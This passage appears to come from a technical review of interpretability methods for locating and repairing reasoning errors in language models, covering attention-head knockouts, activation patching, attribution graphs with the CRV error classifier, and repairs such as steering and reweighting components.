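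Other models may fail in a different place. Llama 3 8B made 72.4% of its errors on the coin problems at the very end, when it copied the final state incorrectly.

These main types became more common as the problems got longer, while the others changed little. Li and colleagues suggest that longer problems intensify a competition between right and wrong signals inside the model. The increase could also occur because a 50-step problem has five times as many names to get wrong as a 10-step one. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare the error rate at the same step, such as step eight, in short and long problems.

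The concentration of errors helps with debugging, whatever its cause, because the developer can test the token where the model writes a name instead of searching hundreds of tokens.

### Which heads produced the wrong names

To find the components responsible for the wrong names, Li and colleagues examined ten correct and ten incorrect name predictions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first looked for answer-writing heads, which put the predicted name into the residual stream near the end of the computation. They subtracted each head's output from the stream and measured how much this lowered the name's probability in the logit lens. For the strongest heads, the probability fell by about 80%. When they repeated the test with random tokens, subtracting a head's output never lowered the probability by more than about 6%.

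Six of the top ten answer-writing heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. The team decoded two of these six on the wrong predictions and found both names present. The wrong name ranked higher, at 2.5 on average among all tokens, compared with 4.3 for the right name.

The difference between right and wrong predictions arose earlier. The team knocked out each of the model's 784 heads at every position and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted name. A few heads in layers 0 and 3 were essential for both right and wrong predictions. Apart from those, the heads that supported right names were almost entirely different from the ones that supported wrong names.

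Knocking out a single head in the second group could correct the error. Removing any one of four of these heads raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6. The team then tried single knockouts on 100 new wrong predictions and 300 new right ones for the coin and multiplication tasks. The knockouts corrected many of the errors and left most of the right predictions unchanged. After a correction, 14 of the 15 heads that contributed most were the same as in an ordinary right prediction, which suggests that the model had returned to its normal way of recalling names.

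This is good evidence that these heads contribute to the error, though it is less clear what they do. The team calls them "erroneous processing heads", but three of the four are in the first layer, where a head can read only the original token vectors. Such a head can't contain a mistaken line of reasoning. It may just pass on a simple pattern, such as which names appear more than once, that later layers misuse.

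### Correcting the errors automatically

The knockouts above required knowing where the error was and which head to remove. Li and colleagues built a system that tries to do both while the model is writing:

- It computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and steps in if the entropy exceeds 0.3.
- A small language model, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads the text so far and ranks a short list of candidate heads. The list for Qwen2.5-7B has eight heads.
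- The software knocks out each of the top three heads separately and takes a majority vote on the next token.

The small model learned from errors in five of the tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it picked a head that fixed the error 80% of the time on those tasks and 53% of the time on the other two. (The team had left out the few errors that no candidate head could fix.)

The team also ran a version that is given the exact locations of the errors. It requires the right answers, so it can't work on new problems, but it lets the team measure the quality of the knockouts separately from that of the trigger. The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks with 100 problems each.

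| Model | Unchanged | Automatic correction | Told where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because some models got longer problems than others. The gain for Qwen3-8B is about 11 problems out of 700, so it could be partly chance. This model was also already close to 100% on several tasks.

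For Qwen2.5-7B, the automatic version achieved only about a third of the gain possible with known error positions, probably mainly because of the entropy trigger. The model's average entropy at the wrong tokens was between 0.07 and 0.24 depending on the task, below the threshold of 0.3, so the trigger must miss many errors. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also interfere with more correct tokens.

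Even with known error positions, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 39% of the problems. When multiplying a three-digit number by a six-digit one, Llama 3 8B scored 0% without help, with the automatic correction and with known error positions.

A knockout can only uncover a right answer that the model was already computing, and Llama 3 8B may not have been computing one for these products. Or the knockouts may have fixed some digits but left at least one other mistake in every problem. The second explanation has some support, because the team found heads in this model whose removal made the right digit more likely. Either way, a developer who sees a zero like this should consider a calculator or more training instead of looking for more heads to remove.

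To test whether the method works simply by giving the model a second try, the team removed the model's original token from the options and sampled another. This helped only slightly on the coin problems and substantially reduced accuracy on multiplication and on a task about navigating folders, so knockouts do more than force a second choice.

The strength of this control depends on when it acts. If the entropy trigger activates the control at a correct token, the control forces the model to write a wrong one, whereas a knockout can leave the correct token in place. The fairest comparison would apply both methods only at known errors.

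Choosing randomly from the candidate heads also did worse than using the small model's choices, so it matters which head the software removes.

Outside the seven tasks, the gains were smaller. On a version of GSM8K with longer problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 52.7% to 54.4%. The team also tried a simpler variant, with one fixed head for each of three tasks, on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the responses became 14% shorter.

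### Answers that change when the wording changes

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) studied a different kind of failure. They rewrote 677 GSM8K problems without affecting the solutions, either by replacing the names or by changing how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when the model solved the original problem but failed the rewritten version.

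For each model, they tried to repair 60 flips by patching. They replaced the residual stream at the changed tokens with the saved values from the original problem, one layer at a time. In a separate test, they set one layer's MLP output to zero. A flip counted as repaired if this worked at any layer.

| Model | Flipped answers | Repaired by restoring activations | Repaired by removing an MLP layer |
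|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama 3 8B and spread out in the other two models. They call the failures in Qwen2.5-7B "entangled" because removing MLP layers repaired more of them than removing attention layers did.

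The zero for Qwen2.5-7B is odd, though. If the two versions of a problem line up token by token, restoring every changed position after the first layer would almost turn the rewritten problem back into the original, which the model had solved. That should repair at least a few flips in any model.

A likely explanation is that the tokens in many pairs didn't line up. "5 dollars" puts its tokens in a different order from "$5" and may have a different number of them, so the patch could put an activation in the wrong place. Number changes caused more flips than name changes in all three models. If misalignment is the reason, the result is weak evidence about where the failures arise in Qwen2.5-7B. Running the name changes separately, using only names with the same number of tokens, would help test this explanation.

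The two columns of repairs also differ for Qwen2.5-7B, where no restoration worked but removing an MLP layer repaired nearly half of the flips. This could mean some layer amplifies the effect of the new wording. But removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and some repairs may be luck because there were 28 layers to try. The study reports no test of removal on rewritten problems that the model had solved, so one can't tell how often the same removal would break a right answer.

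The result for Llama 3 8B is the most convincing, because restoring and removing both worked for most of its flips. But the best permanent repair that Han and colleagues tried corrected only 12.2% of this model's flips. Patching has an advantage over permanent repairs because it uses the saved activation from a run that already went right.

Not all failures in Qwen2.5-7B are spread out, since Li and colleagues corrected wrong names in this model by removing single heads. Whether a failure is localised seems to depend on the failure and the test as well as the model.

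### Heads that the model needs for correct deductions

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) instead looked for the attention heads responsible for correct logical steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Phi-4 and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3.

The problems consist of facts such as "Q is true" and rules such as "If Q then P". At each step, a model has to choose a fact, decide whether to add another one, and choose a rule that applies. Most of the tokens that the models gave a probability below 0.8 came from these three decisions. Nearly everything else in the trace was predictable formatting.

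Their prompt pairs are a good template for patching experiments. To study how the model chooses a fact, they changed "Q is true" to "K is true" and made the same change in the list of known facts. The two prompts have the same structure but lead to different next tokens. To study how the model chooses a rule, they changed one rule's condition so that the rule no longer applied.

Patching the altered text in each pair showed which heads read the information, and patching the token just before the decision showed which heads used it. The reading heads were mostly in earlier layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring one head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 0.3 on average, so the signal for choosing a rule was quite localised.

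They also used path patching, which tests the connection between two heads. The software changes the first head's output, records how this alters the second head's output, and puts only the second head's altered output into an otherwise normal run. If the answer changes, the first head influences it through the second. Some heads had several functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in layers 10 and 11 helped to read facts, rules and the conditions of rules.

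With all heads intact, Llama 3.1 8B got about 50% of the steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%. When the team removed the heads they had linked to the three decisions, about 3% of the total, step accuracy fell to nearly zero in all four models. Removing a random 3% of heads reduced accuracy much less.

Final-answer accuracy was misleading here. After the knockouts, Phi-4 still scored 44.6% on a true-or-false benchmark because it produced text in the right format and then guessed.

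Removing all of these heads also hurt the models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the heads aren't only for deduction. Nguyen and colleagues call this loss slight in their introduction, but in their results they describe it as substantially larger than the loss from removing random heads.

The method finds heads that the model needs to answer correctly, so it doesn't identify the cause of an error. A model may fail because one of these heads reads the wrong rule, or because a head outside the group overrides a correct choice. A developer investigating a wrong deduction could still patch these 30 or so heads first, and move on to the other thousand only if none of those patches restores the right answer.

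### How these tests can mislead

The choice of prompts can affect the result more than one might expect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite earlier findings that different ways of altering a prompt lead to different components, and that a circuit found with one template doesn't always hold for paraphrases. (A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour.)

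Suppose every good prompt in the arithmetic example has small digits and every bad prompt has large ones. The patch would then carry over the size of the numbers as well as the information about the brackets, and the developer couldn't tell which changed the verb. It is better to use many pairs with the digits mixed at random, and to repeat the test with a different kind of pair, such as one that changes the position of the brackets.

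Zhang and colleagues use several paraphrases of the same prompt instead of pairs. They compute the gradient of the task's loss for each paraphrase and look for the directions that the gradients share. In GPT-2 Small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to a circuit that other researchers had already identified. They tested the method only on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, so it is unclear whether it would work on a long trace from an 8B model.

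Backup components can hide the effect of a knockout. When the developer removes a head, the later layers receive a different input, and a head that normally contributes little may supply the missing signal. The output then barely changes, so the removed head looks unimportant. An error can persist in the same way if a second source of "Multiply" replaces the first.

Testing heads in pairs would reveal some of these cases, but the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B make 306,936 pairs. A faster check is to knock out the suspected head and recompute how much every other component pushes towards "Multiply". Any component whose contribution rises sharply may be a backup, and the developer can knock it out together with the suspected head.

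Sometimes no single attention head has much effect, but a group of them may. Dura and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B answer simple word problems with and without writing out its reasoning, then copied activations from the runs with reasoning into the runs without it. Patching one head at a time made no meaningful difference, but patching a selected group together moved the output towards that of the runs with reasoning. If the developer's ranking shows only small effects for every head, they could patch the top ten or twenty together before concluding that attention heads aren't involved.

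The ranking can also change with the sample. If removing any given head fixed an error 20% of the time just by disrupting the model, then in a test on only ten errors, about five of the 784 heads would fix six or more by chance. Those heads would top the ranking and seem to cause the errors, even though they were no more responsible than the others.

Li and colleagues used ten wrong predictions to locate the attention heads, but they report similar results with five and with more than ten. More importantly, they tested the knockouts on new predictions. The developer should choose the heads using one set of failures and measure the effect of knocking them out on different cases, including some that the model already gets right.

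Even a stable result may apply to only one kind of error. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a different head had the largest effect on each of the three tasks. A head that explains wrong names in coin problems is therefore only a candidate cause of the same model's addition errors.

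## Tracing a wrong step through an attribution graph

Patching and knockouts measure how much a component matters, but they show only roughly how components feed into one another. An attribution graph maps these connections for a single prediction, such as "Multiply" in 7\*((5+9)+7).

### Building the graph

The most detailed description of the method comes from Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed it on a small 18-layer model, building on the tracing algorithm from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Zhao and colleagues used an open-source implementation, *circuit-tracer*, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The procedure is roughly this:

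1. Replace every MLP layer with its transcoder, so that the computation runs through features instead of neurons.
2. Run the text and record the active features. Llama's transcoders keep 128 features per layer at each token, so a text of 100 tokens has about 410,000 of them.
3. Work out what each transcoder gets wrong, which is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output. Add this difference back as an "error node", so that the final output matches the original model's.
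4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from this run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
5. Pick the output token and work backwards, calculating how much each node contributed to each later one.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Each contribution becomes the weight of an edge. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, who trace how a model writes computer code, give the formula for transcoders that each cover one layer:

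$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(\mathbf{v}^{\text{in}}_t)^{\top} J_{s \to t}\,\mathbf{v}^{\text{out}}_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $\mathbf{v}^{\text{out}}_s$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{v}^{\text{in}}_t$ is the pattern the target feature detects. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ carries the source's vector through the frozen attention heads to the target's layer and position.

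Suppose a "multiplication" feature has two main inputs. A feature for the "7\*" at the start of the expression has an activation of 6 and a connection weight of 1.5, so it contributes 9. A feature for the open bracket has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of −0.5, so it contributes −2. The total is 7, and the multiplication feature fires. From this graph, the developer would suspect that the model had detected the bracket but that the "7\*" outweighed it.

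Real graphs are much larger, and Ameisen and colleagues report millions of edges even for short prompts. Their default pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Zhao and colleagues traced each graph back from up to ten likely next tokens, allowed up to 4,096 features, and kept the nodes and edges that accounted for about 80% of the influence on those tokens.

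The features also need labels. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to label features in graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, GPT-5 mini is given only five passages in which the feature is active and the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, so its labels can easily be too broad.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show which information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that "National" mattered mainly by directing attention, which the graph leaves out.

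This is a serious gap for debugging. If Llama wrote "Multiply" because a head did not attend to the open bracket, the graph would show what the head picked up instead, but not why it missed the bracket. Such causes are likely to lie in attention, since Li and colleagues traced the wrong names in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to attention heads. Attention patterns also seem to carry information about errors. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) treats attention weights as a graph and finds bottlenecks in it when a model makes things up, though the exact signature differs among three model families.

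The transcoders' mistakes leave another gap, because error nodes have no incoming edges and a path that leads to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their 18-layer model on features without error nodes, its top token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out easy tokens, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. They also used cross-layer transcoders, which did better than the single-layer kind used by Zhao and colleagues, who publish training curves for their Llama transcoders but no match rate.

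Adding the error nodes back makes the outputs match, but it doesn't guarantee that the features compute them the same way the MLP layers do. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and found that the effects mostly agreed with the graph.

A graph also contains only the features that were active, so if a feature for the open bracket should have fired and didn't, the graph has no node for it. To find the missing feature, the developer would have to draw a second graph for a similar expression where the model writes "Add", and look for features that appear only there.

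Some graphs are hard to interpret even when they are clear. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a wrong answer to a competition maths problem, for which the graph assigned most of the influence to the marker that begins every text and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. The paper concludes that the model had a built-in preference for the wrong token. That may be right, but activations at this marker are unusual. Zhao and colleagues had to leave them out of transcoder training because they made the training unstable. A simple test is to change a number in the reasoning and see whether the wrong token becomes less likely.

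### Using graphs to detect wrong steps

Nobody can read 155,000 graphs, one for each arithmetic step in the dataset of Zhao and colleagues. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), therefore reduces each graph to a fixed list of measurements and trains a classifier on them. The measurements come in three families:

| Family | Main measurements |
|---|---|
| Global statistics | Number of active features; feature and error nodes left after pruning; probability of the top next token; entropy |
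| Node influence and activation | Average influence of the nodes; influence of error nodes; mean, maximum and spread of feature activations; active features per layer |
| Topology | Number and weight of edges; density; centrality; disconnected pieces; shortest path from an input token to the output |

Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges, $|E| / (|V|(|V|-1))$ for a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges. Centrality measures how much the graph depends on a few hubs, for instance by counting the shortest paths through each node. Zhao and colleagues expected a long or missing path from the prompt to the output to suggest that the model was ignoring the question.

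The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. The choice of classifier doesn't seem to matter much, since logistic regression on the same measurements scored slightly lower on arithmetic and slightly higher on Boolean logic and GSM8K.

Where the graph starts matters for debugging. Zhao and colleagues draw it at the last token of the step, after the model has written the whole step. In the arithmetic example, such a graph explains what the model writes after "7 \* 14 = 98", not why it chose "Multiply" several tokens earlier.

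They also tried drawing the graph at the end of the previous step. The score fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean logic, and hardly changed on GSM8K. Detection works better with the later graph, perhaps because it includes the model's reaction to its own mistake. But to find the cause, a developer needs a graph from before the mistake, ideally at the token just before "Multiply".

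### How well it detects them

These scores are AUROC values on a scale from 0 to 100. Each is the percent chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one.

Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with ten baselines on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Five were black-box methods, such as the probability of the top token at the end of the step. The other five were gray-box methods. Three of these track how activations change from layer to layer, and two are trained probes, one linear and one a small neural network.

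| Dataset | Best baseline | Better of the two probes | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.81 (top-token probability) | 53.63 | 75.87 |
| Arithmetic | 76.45 (energy) | 54.41 | 92.47 |
| GSM8K | 62.55 (energy) | 56.02 | 70.17 |

Energy, the strongest baseline on two of the datasets, is $-\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Unlike a probability, it depends on how large the logits are overall.

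CRV has a large lead on arithmetic, but its Boolean result is less certain because a fifth of that dataset contains only about 50 wrong steps. With so few, the AUROC of 75.87 could easily be off by 8 points in either direction, though even 8 points lower it would still be above the best baseline.

Even with an AUROC of 92.47, most of the steps CRV flags can be correct, because wrong steps are rare. In a set of 10,000 arithmetic steps with an error rate of 1.2%, 120 steps are wrong. With the flagging threshold set to catch 95% of errors, CRV catches 114 of them and misses 6. It also flags 37.09% of the 9,880 correct steps, or about 3,665, so only 3% of the flagged steps are wrong.

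| Per 10,000 steps | Wrong steps | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 20 | 19 | 7,901 | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,665 | 3.0% |
| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | 7,436 | 7.8% |

On arithmetic, the flags would let a person skip 62% of the steps and still find nearly every error. On the other two datasets, they are hardly better than picking steps at random.

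A developer rarely needs to find every error. Twenty clear cases may be enough to start debugging, and a stricter threshold would produce far fewer false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of correct flags averaged over all levels of strictness, is 28.92% for arithmetic, compared with about 1.2% for guessing. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, reached 43.68% on the same measurements. So it makes sense to read the highest-scoring steps first and stop when there are enough real errors to work with.

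But CRV needs a graph for every step before it can rank any of them, and Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for routine verification. A program or an ordinary verifier is therefore still better for triage.

### What the classifier may have learned

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of problem could find errors in another kind. Each number in the table is an AUROC.

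| Trained on | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the energy baseline, which needs no training. This is surprising because GSM8K problems involve a lot of arithmetic. Two of the scores are below 50, so those classifiers tended to give correct steps higher error scores than incorrect ones. Training on all three datasets raised the GSM8K score to 70.62, about the same as training on GSM8K alone, but lowered the Boolean logic score by more than ten points.

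Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different structural signatures. But the classifier may have partly learned properties of each dataset that happen to correlate with errors, such as text length. They highlight the number of active features as one of the measurements that are highly predictive on GSM8K, but they keep 128 features per layer at each token, so this number must be nearly proportional to the length of the text. Longer expressions produce more errors, so a classifier could do fairly well just by counting tokens.

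There is some evidence against this explanation. On arithmetic, CRV kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, so it isn't merely separating long expressions from short ones. But even with the number of operators fixed, the text gets longer with every step, and errors may be more common at some steps than at others. Training the same classifier on only text length and step number would show how much of the score comes from them, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

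Their random split might also raise the classifier's score slightly. They train on 80% of the synthetic data and test on the rest, and don't mention keeping all the steps of one expression together. Mehrafarin and Konstas, who train probes on Llama 3.1 8B, split their data by question, so no probe is trained on traces from its test questions. CRV would be easy to rerun this way.

I am also cautious about their two-dimensional plot of the results, where the wrong steps form a dense cluster inside a wider cloud of correct ones.

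The paper calls the area outside the cluster, which only correct steps reach, a "zone of computational integrity". But there are about 14 correct steps for every wrong one on GSM8K, and far more on the other datasets, so the correct steps would spread over a wider area even if the two groups had the same distribution.

### Does the graph add anything to a good probe?

CRV beats the two trained probes by a wide margin, but those probes seem weaker than they should be. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, the best layer for both was layer 0, which holds the token vectors before the network has done any computation. The average of these vectors over a step records little more than which words it contains. Other researchers got much better results from probes on similar models, including an AUROC of 0.81 for whole traces by Llama 3.1 8B. Judging a single step is a different task, so the numbers aren't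 directly comparable, but a stronger probe might narrow the gap.

The comparison also favours CRV because each probe uses only one layer, while the graph measurements cover all 32. A fairer comparison would use a probe that combines several layers and train it on equal numbers of right and wrong steps.

Zhao and colleagues' own ablations raise a similar doubt about the graph's structure. They removed one family of measurements at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier:

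| Measurements | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Without node influence and activation | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without topology | 90.89 | 39.19% |

Topology, the family of measurements that describes the graph's shape, mattered least. Several of the other measurements, such as activation statistics and the number of active features per layer, don't need edges in principle, so a developer could get versions of them by running the transcoders without tracing. The families overlap, so removing one may understate its value, but a classifier trained on untraced features is an obvious missing baseline.

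*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to follow how a trace develops across layers and over time. Averaged over five datasets, its classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.737 on Llama 3.1, while the best single-layer probe reached 0.644. The classifier used no attribution graphs, so part of CRV's lead may also come from reading many layers. This evidence is indirect, because the classifier looks for unfaithful traces rather than wrong steps. On one dataset, a simple probe on Qwen3 also had a slightly higher AUROC than the classifier.

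*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces graphs back from a probe instead of an output token, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The structure of the graph differed between layers where the probe was accurate and layers where it wasn't. A simpler experiment would settle whether graph measurements help detect errors beyond what activations reveal. It would train one classifier on activations, one on graph measurements and one on both, using the same reasoning steps. No one seems to have published that comparison for reasoning errors.

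The closest successor to CRV is CodeCircuit, which shares an author with it. CodeCircuit built a graph for each line of code written by Gemma-2-2B-it and used GPT-4o to label the lines. Its AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 68.06 for Java and 72.21 for C++, while no baseline exceeded 60. None of the baselines was a trained probe, so this result doesn't resolve the doubt either. CodeCircuit describes the error signals as shared across languages, but a classifier trained on one language and tested on another scored only 53 to 62.

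*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports average differences in graph structure between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers by Gemma 3 4B, a small sample from a different task. Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended attribution graphs, as Neuronpedia describes, but no independent group appears to have repeated CRV on Llama.

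Long traces remain a problem for all of these methods. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, note that CRV works only on short ones. To reduce computation, they trace a few tokens per sentence, choosing those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. A developer could use the same criteria to decide where to draw graphs in a long trace.

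### Two repairs

Detection aside, Zhao and colleagues used their graphs to repair two wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

For 7\*((5+9)+7), the team found an unusually high activation in a late layer and traced it to feature 91814, the last-layer multiplication feature. When they set this feature to zero, the model gave the right answer.

The other expression was −(5+(4\*9)). The model correctly computed 41 for the part in brackets, but then wrote "Subtract 41 from −1" and got −42. This time the analysis suggested that a multiplication signal was too weak. The team amplified a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, and the model multiplied −1 by 41 to get the correct answer, −41.

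The repairs show that changing one feature can change the course of a solution, but they are much weaker evidence about why the model went wrong. Zhao and colleagues chose both cases and don't report how often such repairs succeed across the roughly 1,900 wrong steps in their arithmetic dataset. They also don't report what happens when they change a random feature by the same amount, or whether the repairs break correct steps.

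Feature 91814 is in the last MLP layer, which limits what the first repair can show. After that layer, the model only normalises the vector and multiplies it by the output matrix. No attention head reads the result, so the feature can affect later steps only through the token that the software writes. Setting the feature to zero is much like lowering the scores of "Multiply" and similar tokens by hand.

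If so, the repair may simply have blocked the wrong word and let the model write its next choice, "Add". It would be easy to repeat the second-choice control that Li and colleagues ran for their knockouts, by forbidding "Multiply" for one token and checking whether the model reaches 147.

The third step of the repaired trace correctly begins with "Multiply", which is also puzzling. Either the team had released the feature by then, or the model can write "Multiply" without it, in which case the feature would be one of several sources of the word.

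It is similarly unclear whether amplifying a multiplication feature helped the model interpret the minus sign as multiplication by −1 or just made "Multiply" more likely than "Subtract". Writing "Multiply" into the trace by hand would help distinguish the two. This repair amplifies multiplication while the other suppresses it, so turning multiplication down permanently would fix one expression and probably do nothing for the other.

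*CodeCircuit* has an example that is more informative in one respect, because it involves a feature in the middle layers, which can affect later computation as well as the next token. Gemma-2-2B-it wrote a binary search, a method for finding a value in a sorted list, and updated the upper limit with `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, which can make the program loop forever. When He et al. zeroed the feature, the model wrote the correct line. They interpret the feature as a "greedy matching" habit, but this is again a single chosen case without a random-feature control.

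Tracing an output back only to a late feature often reveals little more than the output itself. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the features that contributed most to a reasoning model's "Wait" promote backtracking words. To explain the early "Multiply", the developer would have to follow the edges into feature 91814 to find out what activated it, which Zhao and colleagues don't report.

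The developer could then zero the strongest of those earlier features, one at a time, and compare the effect with zeroing random features of similar activation. The test should cover many expressions of the form a\*((b+c)+d), including some that the model gets right, and use the original MLP layers as well as the transcoders. If zeroing an earlier feature often turns "Multiply" into "Add" and zeroing random ones doesn't, that feature is a good candidate for the cause. If only zeroing the last-layer feature has this effect, the cause is probably further back, possibly in the attention patterns that the graph holds fixed.

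## Choosing a repair and checking that it holds

Once the developer has some evidence for a suspected cause from patching or knockouts, it usually makes sense to start with the most reversible repair that fits the diagnosis. Undoing a prompt change takes a minute, but undoing a round of reinforcement learning means going back to an old checkpoint and losing whatever else the model learned in that round.

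| Repair | What changes | When the diagnosis favours it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt or decoding | The input text, or how the software picks tokens | The prompt lacks information, the model needs more written steps, or sampling picked an unlikely token | The new prompt also affects unrelated requests |
| Steering | A vector added to the residual stream | The right answer is present but outweighed | The right direction differs between questions |
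| Reweighting components | The strength of chosen heads or neurons | Some components reliably favour the right token | The same components do other work elsewhere |
| Editing weights | A few matrices, by a calculated amount | The model has stored a wrong fact | Many edits interfere with one another |
| Fine-tuning selected components | The weights of chosen heads or MLP layers | A skill is weak across many related cases | Training shifts the skill to other components |
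| New data or reinforcement learning | Potentially every weight | The knowledge or skill is absent | Other behaviour changes too |

### Repairs that leave the weights alone

In the arithmetic example, the developer could prompt Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write out what remains of the expression after each step. The text after step one would then include 7\*(14+7), so the model wouldn't have to combine the original expression with its first result. A reminder to follow the order of operations would probably help less, because the model's output already stated that rule just before breaking it.

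The developer can also sample several traces and take the most common answer. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of reaching 147 and otherwise ends at 105. A majority vote over five attempts is right 84% of the time. If the chance per attempt is 40%, the vote is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when most attempts make the same error.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues cover the repairs that act on activations in a survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). Some of these methods change the strength of something the model already computes, while others add a vector to the residual stream:

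$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{l} = \mathbf{h}^{l} + k\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the direction to add at layer $l$ and $k$ is its strength. In *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tried this on Gemma2-9B with questions from StrategyQA, where a yes-or-no answer depends on facts that the question doesn't state. When asked whether Persephone would be a good consultant to a landscape architect, the model recalled that she is the goddess of the underworld and answered no. The useful fact was her connection with spring.

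The team read all 167 of the model's failures on the training questions and attributed 74% to recalling a wrong or irrelevant fact. The right fact was usually among the model's five most probable tokens, which suggests that it was present but outweighed. Adding a feature for the right fact at layer 37 corrected 93% of the failures. However, choosing that feature requires already knowing which fact the model needs, such as Persephone's link to spring. The experiment therefore supports the diagnosis but doesn't provide a repair that would work on new questions.

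### Strengthening the reliable heads

Reweighting doesn't require a separate direction for each answer. Li and colleagues used an extreme form of it by knocking out heads during generation. One can also strengthen the components that tend to be right.

Rai, Moran and colleagues did this for a basic error in *Failure by Interference* (NeurIPS, 2025). Language models that write code sometimes produce the wrong number of closing parentheses. To complete `print(str(str(str(123`, a model has to write four. In the models they studied, any run of one to four closing parentheses is a single token, so the model has to choose between four tokens.

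The tests covered four GPT-2 models (the smallest has 124 million parameters), CodeLlama-7b, Llama2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. All seven always got one and two parentheses right, but most did badly on three and four. The GPT-2 models never got four right.

To find out why, the team applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads and MLP neurons at the last position, and noted which of the four tokens each one favoured. They called a component's mechanism sound if the component favoured the right token at least 70% of the time for more than one of the four bracket counts.

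Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate for one of the four counts, 6 for two, and only head 0 in layer 30 for all four. That head attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open. On its own, it was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model was right 96% of the time.

Each neuron can rank the tokens only in one order or its reverse, because it adds a fixed vector multiplied by a positive or negative coefficient. When its coefficient is positive, one CodeLlama neuron ranks ")" near the bottom and both ")))" and "))))" near the top, so it promotes the last two together, although only one can be right.

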